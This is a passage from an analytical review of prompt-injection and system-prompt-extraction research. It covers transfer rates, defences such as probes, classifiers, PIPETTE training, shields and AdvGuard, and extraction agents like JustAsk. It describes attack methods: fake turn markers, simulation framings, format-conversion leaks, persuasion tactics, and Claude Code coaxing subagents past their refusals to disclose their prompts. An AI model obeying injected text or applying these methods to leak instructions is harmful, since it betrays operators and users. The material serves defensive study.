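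Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker targeting a strong model therefore gains little from practising in private on a weak open-weight one. They have to practise on the strong model itself, through a service whose provider may notice the repeated attempts, but an attack that works there will probably work on most other models too.

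Some attacks needed few changes between targets. One participant wrote a template that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation and the injected text as its control panel. With small edits, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another common method, imitating the markers that separate the user's turn from other text, was among the most successful against both the Claude and the GPT models. One would expect this if the markers are just more text in the same sequence.

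An attack that succeeded once didn't always work again on the same model, because a model's output varies from run to run. The competition scored each attempt only once, so a single success may have been partly luck.

### Figures for models from 2026

Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes results for several companies' models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

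| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against Sol. The single-attempt rate for Sol was higher than the rate for fifteen attempts against Opus 5.

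Anthropic chose this comparison and published it as part of a product launch, which is a reason for some caution. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had filters. Any such filters would probably have helped the competitors. A more serious worry is that developers may have trained on similar attacks. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave the participating laboratories the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. OpenAI and Meta had that opportunity too, so it doesn't obviously explain Anthropic's lead, but the low rates may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

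Luna came last with 43.9%, but it resisted all 40 original AgentDojo attacks in the tests by Chang and colleagues, so those older attacks did not reveal its weakness.

### Why fifteen attempts achieve less than expected

An attacker who succeeds against Sol in 3.1% of attempts would have about a 38% chance (1 − 0.969¹⁵) of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts if the attempts were independent. The measured rate is 20.0%, so they weren't independent. The same calculation gives about 3.0% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8, compared with measured rates of 2.0% and 5.5%.

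The likely reason is that a model is vulnerable in some scenarios and nearly immune in others, like the assistant that failed with only one invoice layout. Suppose an attack can work only in a share *s* of the scenarios, and that each attempt there succeeds with probability *q*. The average success rate of a single attempt is then *s* × *q*, and the rate within *k* attempts is

$$ASR_k = s\,[1-(1-q)^k]$$

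If 22% of scenarios are vulnerable (*s*) and each attempt against those succeeds 14% of the time (*q*), a single attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time on average across all scenarios. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or about 20% of all scenarios (0.22 × 0.90). Both results match Sol's. Other assumptions would also fit, such as several degrees of vulnerability instead of two, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of how many scenarios are vulnerable.

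When scenarios differ in how easily an attack succeeds, treating attempts as independent always overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts. Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario where the attacker has already succeeded, and little in one where success is nearly impossible. The two estimates move further apart as the number of attempts grows. After 100 independent attempts at 3.1%, an attacker would succeed about 96% of the time, while the rate in the illustration could never exceed 22%.

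In Anthropic's own tests of computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. When Opus 5 reasoned in writing before acting (Anthropic calls this thinking), 0.54% of the attempts worked. All of these roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same 0.54% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

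The average of 0.54% therefore does not match the rate in any of the 14 scenarios. An operator whose agent does the vulnerable job faces a far higher risk, and an attacker who can choose between targets will look for that job. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked is often more informative than the share of attempts that worked, though with 14 scenarios it is a rough measure.

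### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic tested its models in three settings, with and without added safeguards. One safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the share of injection attempts that succeeded when the models used thinking.

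| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |

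The settings aren't strictly comparable, because the attackers differed. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks over repeated attempts. In the coding test, Shade had refined its attacks on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. In the computer-use test, it refined them on the test cases themselves. The browser attacks came from professional human testers, who had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

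Even so, the differences between settings are too large to ignore. Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in coding, but without safeguards nearly 30% of browser attacks on it succeeded. Sonnet 5 was the most robust in the browser but came last of the four Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark. A single injection rate for a model therefore means little without a description of what the agent was doing.

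The effect of thinking isn't consistent either. Turning it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was slightly lower with thinking (30%) than without it (35%).

Safeguards made the largest difference in the browser. With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, across 129 scenarios. An attacker now has to get text past the probes and then a harmful action past a classifier, and text that does one won't necessarily do the other. But vulnerable scenarios may still exist. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

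The probes alone were less effective. They only cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 in computer use from 7.14% to 5.11%, and Shade succeeded in eight of the 14 scenarios with the probes on and seven with them off.

### Training on attacks that worked

Anthropic doesn't explain in these results why Opus 5 is so much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8. The standard way to make a model more robust is to collect injections that work, put them into practice tasks, and train the model until it completes the user's task despite them. Handwritten attacks are too few and too alike for this, so developers often use a second language model as an automated attacker. It receives a reward each time one of its texts hijacks the target model, and can produce thousands of successful attacks.

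*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that an attacker that succeeds more often provides better training material. It used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B the totals were close, at 1,783 attacks for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

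The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task itself and receives a reward for a good result. They tested every trained model on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks it hadn't seen before. One was a fixed text, and the other two kept rewriting themselves for up to about 250 attempts. This table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best:

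| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

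The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But three of the four differences were only one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B the collections were almost the same size. The only larger difference was on Qwen3-4B, at 19 tasks against 11. A simple test that treats those two results as separate samples gives a probability of about 6% that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The study is good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't reliably improve the defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

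### Variety matters more than quantity

He and colleagues think the automated attackers get stuck on tricks that work. Once an attacker finds one, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on these attacks therefore learns from thousands of versions of a few tricks.

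PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards new tricks instead. One language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, and a mathematical procedure reduces these descriptions to a list of basic strategies. Another model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The attacker's bonus is

$$bonus = success \times (1-explained)$$

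where *success* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A successful attack that the list already explains to 0.9 earns a bonus of only 0.1, and one that it explains to 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The system updates the list regularly, so an attacker can't live off one discovery.

Training on attacks collected this way reduced the worst rates in the four setups to between 2.5% and 20.0%, lower in each setup than with either of the older attackers. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B. Size alone therefore can't be what weakened the models trained on PISmith's attacks, but the improvement with PIPETTE could come partly from having more attacks as well as more varied ones. The researchers don't claim that a lack of variety is the only explanation, and they haven't compared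 their rating model's judgments with human judgments.

### Training an agent without making it timid

A model can learn to resist injections by giving up whenever it sees something suspicious, but this leaves the user's task unfinished. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 39 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks before supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15 afterward.

Reinforcement learning can reward both goals together. In the version that He and colleagues started from, the reward for a task under attack is

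$$reward = U\times(1-A)$$

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that obeys the attacker gets zero. So does one that ignores the attacker and then stops halfway, although it has made a completely different mistake. The model gets no indication of which part of its behaviour to change.

PIPETTE adds two things. The agent learns to write down, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether the action it is planning serves the user's request. The training also scores individual tokens, by comparing how likely the model would be to produce each one under two opposite orders:

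$$score=\log\frac{P(token\mid ignore\ the\ injection)}{P(token\mid obey\ the\ injection)}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the model is told to ignore the injection and 0.2 when it is told to obey it, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.1. Developers can compute this score during training because they planted the injection and know where it is, but the finished agent doesn't have that information.

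After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 60 before. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the training clearly hadn't made the model overcautious. On the 40 test tasks, training reduced the success rate of the most effective rewriting attack from 70% to 5% against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, and from 92.5% to 10% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources, but that training had left much room for improvement.

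The model that generated these attacks had only 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and it had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker with more attempts would probably succeed more often. With PIPETTE, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed under the two rewriting attacks also fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

### Detectors that throw out the work

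An operator who can't retrain a model can put a classifier in front of it. Meta's PromptGuard, for example, checks the text each tool returns. In the setup that He and colleagues tested, the software discarded the whole tool result if PromptGuard flagged it. They ran 420 combinations of a user task and an injection on Qwen3-4B with several defences. In the attack below, the injected text imitates the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

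| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard, another classifier | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the defences, with one successful attack in 420. But the agent it protected completed only 68 of the 420 user tasks, compared with 134 for an agent with no protection. An agent can carry out both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so some of the 134 completed tasks were accompanied by a successful attack. If PromptGuard flagged the supplier's invoice because of its line of white text, the clerk would lose the invoice's figures along with the injected text.

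Without an attack, PromptGuard did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance, so an operator who tested it only on clean data would miss the problem. With Llama-8B, PromptGuard reduced the share of tasks completed from 40.21% to 31.96% even without an attack.

PromptGuard's protection was also uneven. With PromptGuard in place, an attack that draws on knowledge of the agent's tools still succeeded in 31.19% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 41.90% without a defence. PIGuard reduced the success rate to 4.29%. The test used only fixed attack texts, and an adaptive attack might well get past either classifier.

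A detector that discards whole documents also lets attackers degrade an agent's performance with prompt injections that the model would not obey. Someone who wants to stop a firm's agent from processing a rival's invoices only has to add text that sets off the detector. More obvious injections work better because the detector is more likely to catch them.

A low attack success rate should be reported alongside how many tasks the agent completed. Anthropic's browser results for auto mode count only successful attacks, so the 0% rate doesn't measure how many users' tasks the safeguards interrupted.

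## How hidden instructions are extracted, and what protects them

Making a model disobey its operator and making it reveal the operator's instructions are different attacks, and researchers were measuring them separately by 2022. In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro built small applications from example prompts on OpenAI's website. Each application pasted the user's text into a fixed prompt and sent the result to GPT-3. The attack text was meant either to make the model drop its task and print a phrase the attacker had chosen (goal hijacking) or to make it print the application's own instructions (prompt leaking). On the text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3, hijacking succeeded about 59% of the time and leaking about 24%.

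That model had no separate system prompt and is long out of use, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The gap between them probably arose because a hijack required the model to produce only one short phrase, while a leak required it to copy a longer text.

### An agent that asks the questions

Attackers can now use one model to question another. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its system prompt, and it complied. Claude Code passes some of its work to specialised subagents, which at first refused the same request. The researchers then told Claude Code to try other approaches, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts too. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens.

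The researchers then built JustAsk, an agent with 28 methods of asking. Half of them take a single message and half take a whole conversation. Structural methods put the request into a form that the model's safety training may not have covered, such as a formatting task. Persuasive methods exploit the model's training to be helpful, for instance by claiming authority or by starting with small requests. The researchers wrote all the methods themselves, and the agent learns only which one to try next on a particular target. It picks the method *m* with the highest score:

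$$score(m)=r_m+\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_m}}$$

Here *r* is the method's success rate so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the number of attempts with all methods. After ten attempts, a method that worked in two of five tries scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36. A method that failed its only try scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries it again.

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts for each, and reported extracting hidden instructions from all of them. Extraction took 2.8 turns on average. The average was highest, at 4.8 turns, for models that only their developers can run, and was 1.3 turns for variants made by hobbyists. For 33 of the 41 models, a single request asking the model to describe itself was enough. GPT-5.2-codex, one of OpenAI's programming models, took 11 turns.

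### What agreement between answers can prove

For most of these models, the researchers didn't know the true prompt. They therefore tested whether repeated extractions agreed with each other. An embedding model turned each extracted text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

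$$similarity(A,B)=\frac{e_A\cdot e_B}{\|e_A\|\,\|e_B\|}$$

JustAsk measures the similarity between extractions made with the same method and between extractions made with different methods, then averages the two scores. It counts an average of at least 0.7 as a success. ByteDance's UI-TARS, for example, scored 0.817 and 0.613, so its average of 0.715 counted as a success.

A model that invented new instructions each time would probably fail this test, but one that repeated the same false instructions would pass. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the test with two extractions that both describe an assistant that is helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. They treat the resulting score of 0.891 as a confident success, but almost any assistant would describe itself that way.

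The 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to extract. JustAsk reached them through a programming interface, where the customer usually supplies the system prompt. A model with no hidden instructions can still consistently describe habits it acquired in training.

The results suggest that this happened often. By the researchers' grading, 68% of the extractions contained only basic identity and generic guidelines, 29% contained detailed rules, and one model, xAI's Grok, gave the actual text of its prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, claimed to be DeepSeek's R1 model under three methods of questioning and a GPT-4 model under another, and named its real developer under only one. A genuine system prompt would be unlikely to produce such inconsistent answers, yet Step3's score of 0.770 counted as a success.

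The researchers also chose the cut-off after looking at the scores, and the lowest score was 0.715. JustAsk would have succeeded on 37 models with a cut-off of 0.75, on 30 with 0.80, and on 19 with 0.85.

The better evidence comes from products whose prompts are known. Others had already recovered Claude Code's prompts by taking its software package apart, and JustAsk's extraction from one subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the recovered text. The similarity was 0.89 for Grok, whose prompt xAI publishes. For two programming tools with public source code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, it was 0.872 and 0.671. So JustAsk can recover real instructions from products in use, though not equally well from all.

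In a separate test with known prompts, agreement between extractions had a 0.94 correlation with their accuracy. This supports using agreement to judge extractions when a hidden prompt exists, but not when the model has none.

Simpler attacks often do as well as JustAsk. When each attack had three attempts to extract a known prompt from DeepSeek V3, a fixed list of requests called Raccoon scored 0.950 for similarity to the real prompt, and JustAsk scored 0.752. GPT-4o was harder to extract the prompt from, and there JustAsk was slightly ahead, with 0.727 against 0.701.

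### Telling the model to keep quiet

The cheapest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested one on four models, along with a longer instruction of about 2,500 characters that described JustAsk's methods and told the model to refuse if it recognised any of them. This table gives the similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt:

| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Instruction describing the attacks |
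|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0% and the longer one reduced it by 18.4%. These figures don't measure the share of attacks that the instructions stopped.

The test may also make both instructions look weaker than they are. The researchers based the "true" prompts on what JustAsk had extracted earlier, which was largely general principles such as helpfulness and honesty. A model could refuse to disclose anything, describe its principles in general terms, and still score well above zero. However, the researchers tested the longer instruction against the same attacks it described, and an attack it didn't describe might get past it more easily.

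Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, show one way such instructions fail. They wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that all seven of their test models protected against a direct request. They then asked the models to convert these prompts into another format. With structured formats, such as those programmers use for settings files, the attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, and often more than 90%. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests to disclose their instructions, but not requests to convert them.

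The seven models were mostly small or old, and Sahu and colleagues counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak. They also found that tiny changes in the attacker's wording greatly changed the success rate. The same sensitivity can help the operator, since leakage fell considerably when the researchers had a reasoning model reword the system prompts without adding rules against particular attacks.

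### Searching for a better ending

An operator can search for good wording automatically. Jawad and Brunel (2025) do this in *PSM* for a "shield", a short protective text at the end of the system prompt. A language model proposes five shields. The software tests each one against 50 attacks and measures how much of the prompt leaks, giving the worst leaks the most weight. It also checks that the protected model's answers to ordinary questions stay close to reference answers. The software then gives the language model the best shields so far, with their scores, and the model proposes five more.

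The score to minimise, with leakage *L* and usefulness *U*, is

$$score = L+100\times\max(0,\;0.9-U)$$

A shield with leakage of 0.30 and usefulness of 0.95 scores 0.30. A shield with leakage of 0.10 but usefulness of 0.85 scores 0.10 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.10, so the search discards it. The penalty for low usefulness keeps out shields that protect the prompt by making the model refuse everything.

Jawad and Brunel tested the finished shields on attacks they hadn't used in the search. The table gives the success rate of Raccoon's 59 requests on 30 application-style prompts. A second model judged whether each answer contained a full paraphrase of the prompt.

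| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Plain instruction not to reveal | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Filter that blocks copied phrases | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Optimised shield | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The filter blocks any answer that repeats five consecutive words of the prompt. It did slightly better than the shield on GPT-4.1-mini. But when the attacks also asked for the prompt in another language, the filter reduced their success rate on that model only from 59% to 48%, while the shield reduced it to 6%.

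A shield needs no access to the model's internals and adds almost nothing to the running cost. But Jawad and Brunel tested shields only against fixed lists of single messages. They leave longer conversations to future work, and nobody revised an attack after seeing a shield. Their judge also counted an answer as safe if it didn't preserve the prompt's full meaning. A supplier could therefore get just the 5,000-euro threshold from the invoice assistant, and the judge would count the answer as safe.

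### Changing what there is to leak

ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the prompt. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. ProxyPrompt searches for other lists that make the model do the same job as the original prompt, but that turn into meaningless text if the model repeats them. Zheng and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's weights and a way of inserting the lists directly. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic has neither, so the provider would have to offer the protection.

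Prompt Obfuscation, a related technique, also replaces the prompt with an equivalent that is hard to read. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared it with several other defences, including their own system, AdvGuard, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. They used two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, on four small open models. The ranges below cover all eight combinations of attack and model.

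| Defence | Prompts recovered exactly | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Filter on the model's answers | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

PromptKeeper uses a statistical test to judge whether an answer depends suspiciously on the hidden prompt. If so, it generates a new answer with a dummy prompt in place of the hidden one. The simple filter prevented most exact copies, but much of the prompt's meaning still leaked.

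Even a perfectly unreadable replacement for the hidden instructions offers limited protection. It must make the model behave as the original did, so an attacker can ask ordinary questions and work backwards from the answers to instructions that would produce them.

### Watching a series of questions

AdvGuard examines only the user's messages, on the reasoning that an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request leaves a detectable pattern even if each message looks innocent.

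1. A classifier scores each new message on its own, and AdvGuard blocks the message if the estimated risk exceeds 0.8.

2. If the message passes, the software compares it with earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one, provided that they are similar enough. Over time, related messages form clusters.

3. Once a cluster contains 30 messages, the software adds up the similarities along its links. A statistical test then checks whether the total is unusually high compared with other clusters.

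4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in any unusual cluster. It has to distinguish an attack from honest repetition, such as a user who asks for ten revisions of the same letter. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in that session.

In tests where one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary messages. Meta's PromptGuard caught only about 35% of LeakAgent's attacks. AdvGuard added 33 milliseconds per message on average.

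The minimum of 30 messages is the obvious difficulty. JustAsk needed 2.8 turns on average and succeeded on the first attempt with 85% of its targets, so it would usually finish before AdvGuard could use its clusters, leaving only the classifier for single messages. The classifier alone caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests, but 69% in another based on longer conversations. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short attacks may escape early detection, and they exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

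False alarms are also a bigger problem in real traffic, where far fewer than one message in ten is an attack. If one message in a thousand were an attack, a 3.4% false alarm rate would block about 34 legitimate messages for every attack.

### Does a plain instruction work after all?

Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model not to reveal its prompt made little difference. But Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, reported that a similar instruction greatly weakened all six attacks they tested on GPT-4o, including their own, ExtraHerO.

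Their data don't quite support this. They measured similarity in meaning, much as in JustAsk, and the share of the prompt's key terms (such as the names of roles, tools and restrictions) that the attacker recovers. Each cell gives the result without the instruction and then with it.

| Attack | Approach | Similarity | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Asks for the prompt | 54.1 → 49.4 | 13.4% → 2.7% |
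| RememberTheStart | Gets the model to continue a supposed opening | 62.5 → 47.4 | 24.9% → 14.8% |
| ExtraHerO | Asks about one part of the prompt at a time | 81.4 → 72.6 | 49.9% → 14.6% |
| T-GPS | Works backwards from answers | 63.7 → 63.7 | 19.8% → 12.8% |
| output2prompt | Works backwards from answers | 42.4 → 43.2 | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| PRSA | Works backwards from answers | 58.4 → 61.0 | 5.4% → 7.4% |

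Two of the six attacks did slightly better against the instruction. The increases are small and may be chance, but it makes sense that the instruction didn't hurt these attacks. They infer the prompt from the model's answers to harmless questions about itself, which gives the model little reason to refuse.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Averaged over the six attacks, similarity fell by 7%, close to the 6.0% that Zheng and colleagues measured. The two studies used different embedding models, so the near match is partly luck, but the effect is small in both. The recovery of key terms, however, fell by 53%. With the instruction in place, the attacker apparently still gets the gist of the prompt but misses many of the details.

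General similarity can hide a large loss of detail. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, ExtraHerO's extraction from a web-browsing agent called SeeAct had a similarity of 78.0 but contained only 4% of the key terms. Word counts can also mislead. In their example, a copy that tells an agent to refuse to access a calendar scores 84 out of 100 against an original that tells it to access one.

The plain instruction's effect also depends on the model. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, with the same prompts and attacks, it reduced successful extractions by 59% on GPT-4o-mini but by only 14% on GPT-4.1-mini. The instruction can therefore look useful or nearly useless in a study of one model, depending on which model is tested.

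Adaptation might also matter, but neither study shows how much. Li and colleagues state that none of their six attacks was designed to get past a defence. When the service recognised an attack and refused, they ended the attempt and counted it as a failure, whereas a real attacker would open a new chat and try something else. ExtraHerO adjusts its questions to the model's answers, but adjusting to a refusal is a different task. The results of Sahu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who prepares for refusals would recover more of the details. Adding the sentence is still sensible, since it takes almost no effort and stops some careless disclosures.

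### Property to guard, or text to treat as public

Li and colleagues regard the system prompt as intellectual property, as do Jawad and Brunel. Many products consist of a rented model and a carefully developed prompt, and people buy and sell good prompts in online marketplaces. A competitor who extracts such a prompt can copy months of work at almost no cost. The operator can't undo this by changing the prompt, because the competitor keeps the old one. On this view, a defence is worth having even if it stops only most extractions.

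*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, by contrast, tells operators never to treat the prompt as a secret. It says the underlying mistake is putting a password in the prompt, or letting a language model decide which customers may see which records. It adds that attackers can work out many of a model's restrictions by using the application, without seeing the prompt. OWASP therefore advises operators to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt, and to enforce access rules in ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model.

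Zheng and colleagues agree that operators should treat system prompts as effectively public. Their reported success on all 41 models is weaker support for this than it appears, since so many of the extractions were generic. They also dropped an early version of their defence test, which hid keys in the prompts, partly because the keys were impractical to extract. But the advice doesn't depend on every prompt leaking. One leaked password gives an attacker direct access to another system until someone notices and changes it. A company that only wants to protect its prompt's wording may tolerate attacks that succeed 5% of the time, but that rate is far too high if the prompt contains the password to a customer database.

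Leaking an access rule does a different kind of damage, because the attacker learns exactly which rule to get around. The rule might be, for instance, that the assistant shows full records to anyone who claims to be a manager. If software checks the user's identity separately, knowing the rule does little to help the attacker.

A leaked prompt can also help with later attacks. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may reveal when a model relaxes its refusals, such as for educational purposes, and that an attacker can then write a request to fit. Li and colleagues tried to measure this effect for prompt injection. Their injection succeeded in 13.3% of cases without an extracted prompt and in 76.7% with the prompts ExtraHerO had extracted.

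However, the two versions of the injection also differed in wording, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the extracted text. With prompts from output2prompt, which had recovered less than 1% of the key terms, the injection still succeeded in 40.7% of cases. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the new wording, or from adding any text that looked like a system prompt. A fair test would keep the wording the same and replace the extracted prompt with an unrelated one of similar length.

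An operator can follow both schools of thought by sorting the contents of the prompt. The firm with the invoice assistant could move its 5,000-euro rule into the accounting software and have it add up each supplier's invoices over a month, so that two bills of 2,600 euros would trigger the same check as one of 5,200. Any password for the payment system belongs in the software that makes payments. The prompt would then contain only the request for a three-sentence summary, which isn't worth protecting. A company that sells a legal assistant might still have several thousand words of carefully tested drafting advice in its prompt, which could justify a shield or a check on the answers. Neither would have helped against EchoLeak, which stole users' data rather than the operator's instructions.

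## How added text makes a model get its task wrong

An assistant can obey the right person, keep its instructions secret and still get its task wrong because someone has added text to the context. When the supplier's paragraph about last year's credit led the invoice assistant to give a wrong total, the clerk still received a summary in the right format, with a plausible figure. To notice the mistake, the clerk would have to add up the items, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

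Filters don't help much here. The paragraph contains no instruction for an injection classifier to detect, and the software can't ignore untrusted text because the correct total comes from the same invoice. Only someone who already knows the right answer can see the error, so researchers take questions with known answers, add text that doesn't change those answers, and count how many more questions the model gets wrong.

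### From typing errors to a fact about cats

The 2023 benchmark PromptBench tested small changes to the prompt itself, which imitated typing errors, synonyms and differences in style. *PromptRobust* (2023) concluded from these tests that the language models of the time weren't robust enough. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the changes ranged from single characters to the meaning of a whole prompt, and that changes to words did the most damage. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most robust, but *PromptBench* (2023), a paper on the accompanying software, reports that every model was vulnerable to some extent.

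CatAttack adds a short, irrelevant sentence after a question without changing the question itself. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used it against reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. As The Decoder explains, GPT-4o proposed sentences, the cheaper model DeepSeek V3 tried to solve mathematics problems with those sentences attached, and a third model judged the results. They then tried the most effective sentences on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. The same sentence works with many problems, so an attacker doesn't need to see the question.

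One of these sentences, a remark about how much cats sleep, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. For the attack as a whole, the abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports an increase of more than 300%, which The Decoder describes as a tripling, though a 300% increase is a quadrupling. If a model normally fails on 2% of problems, tripling would raise that to 6% and a 300% increase would raise it to 8%. In both cases the model would still solve more than nine problems in ten.

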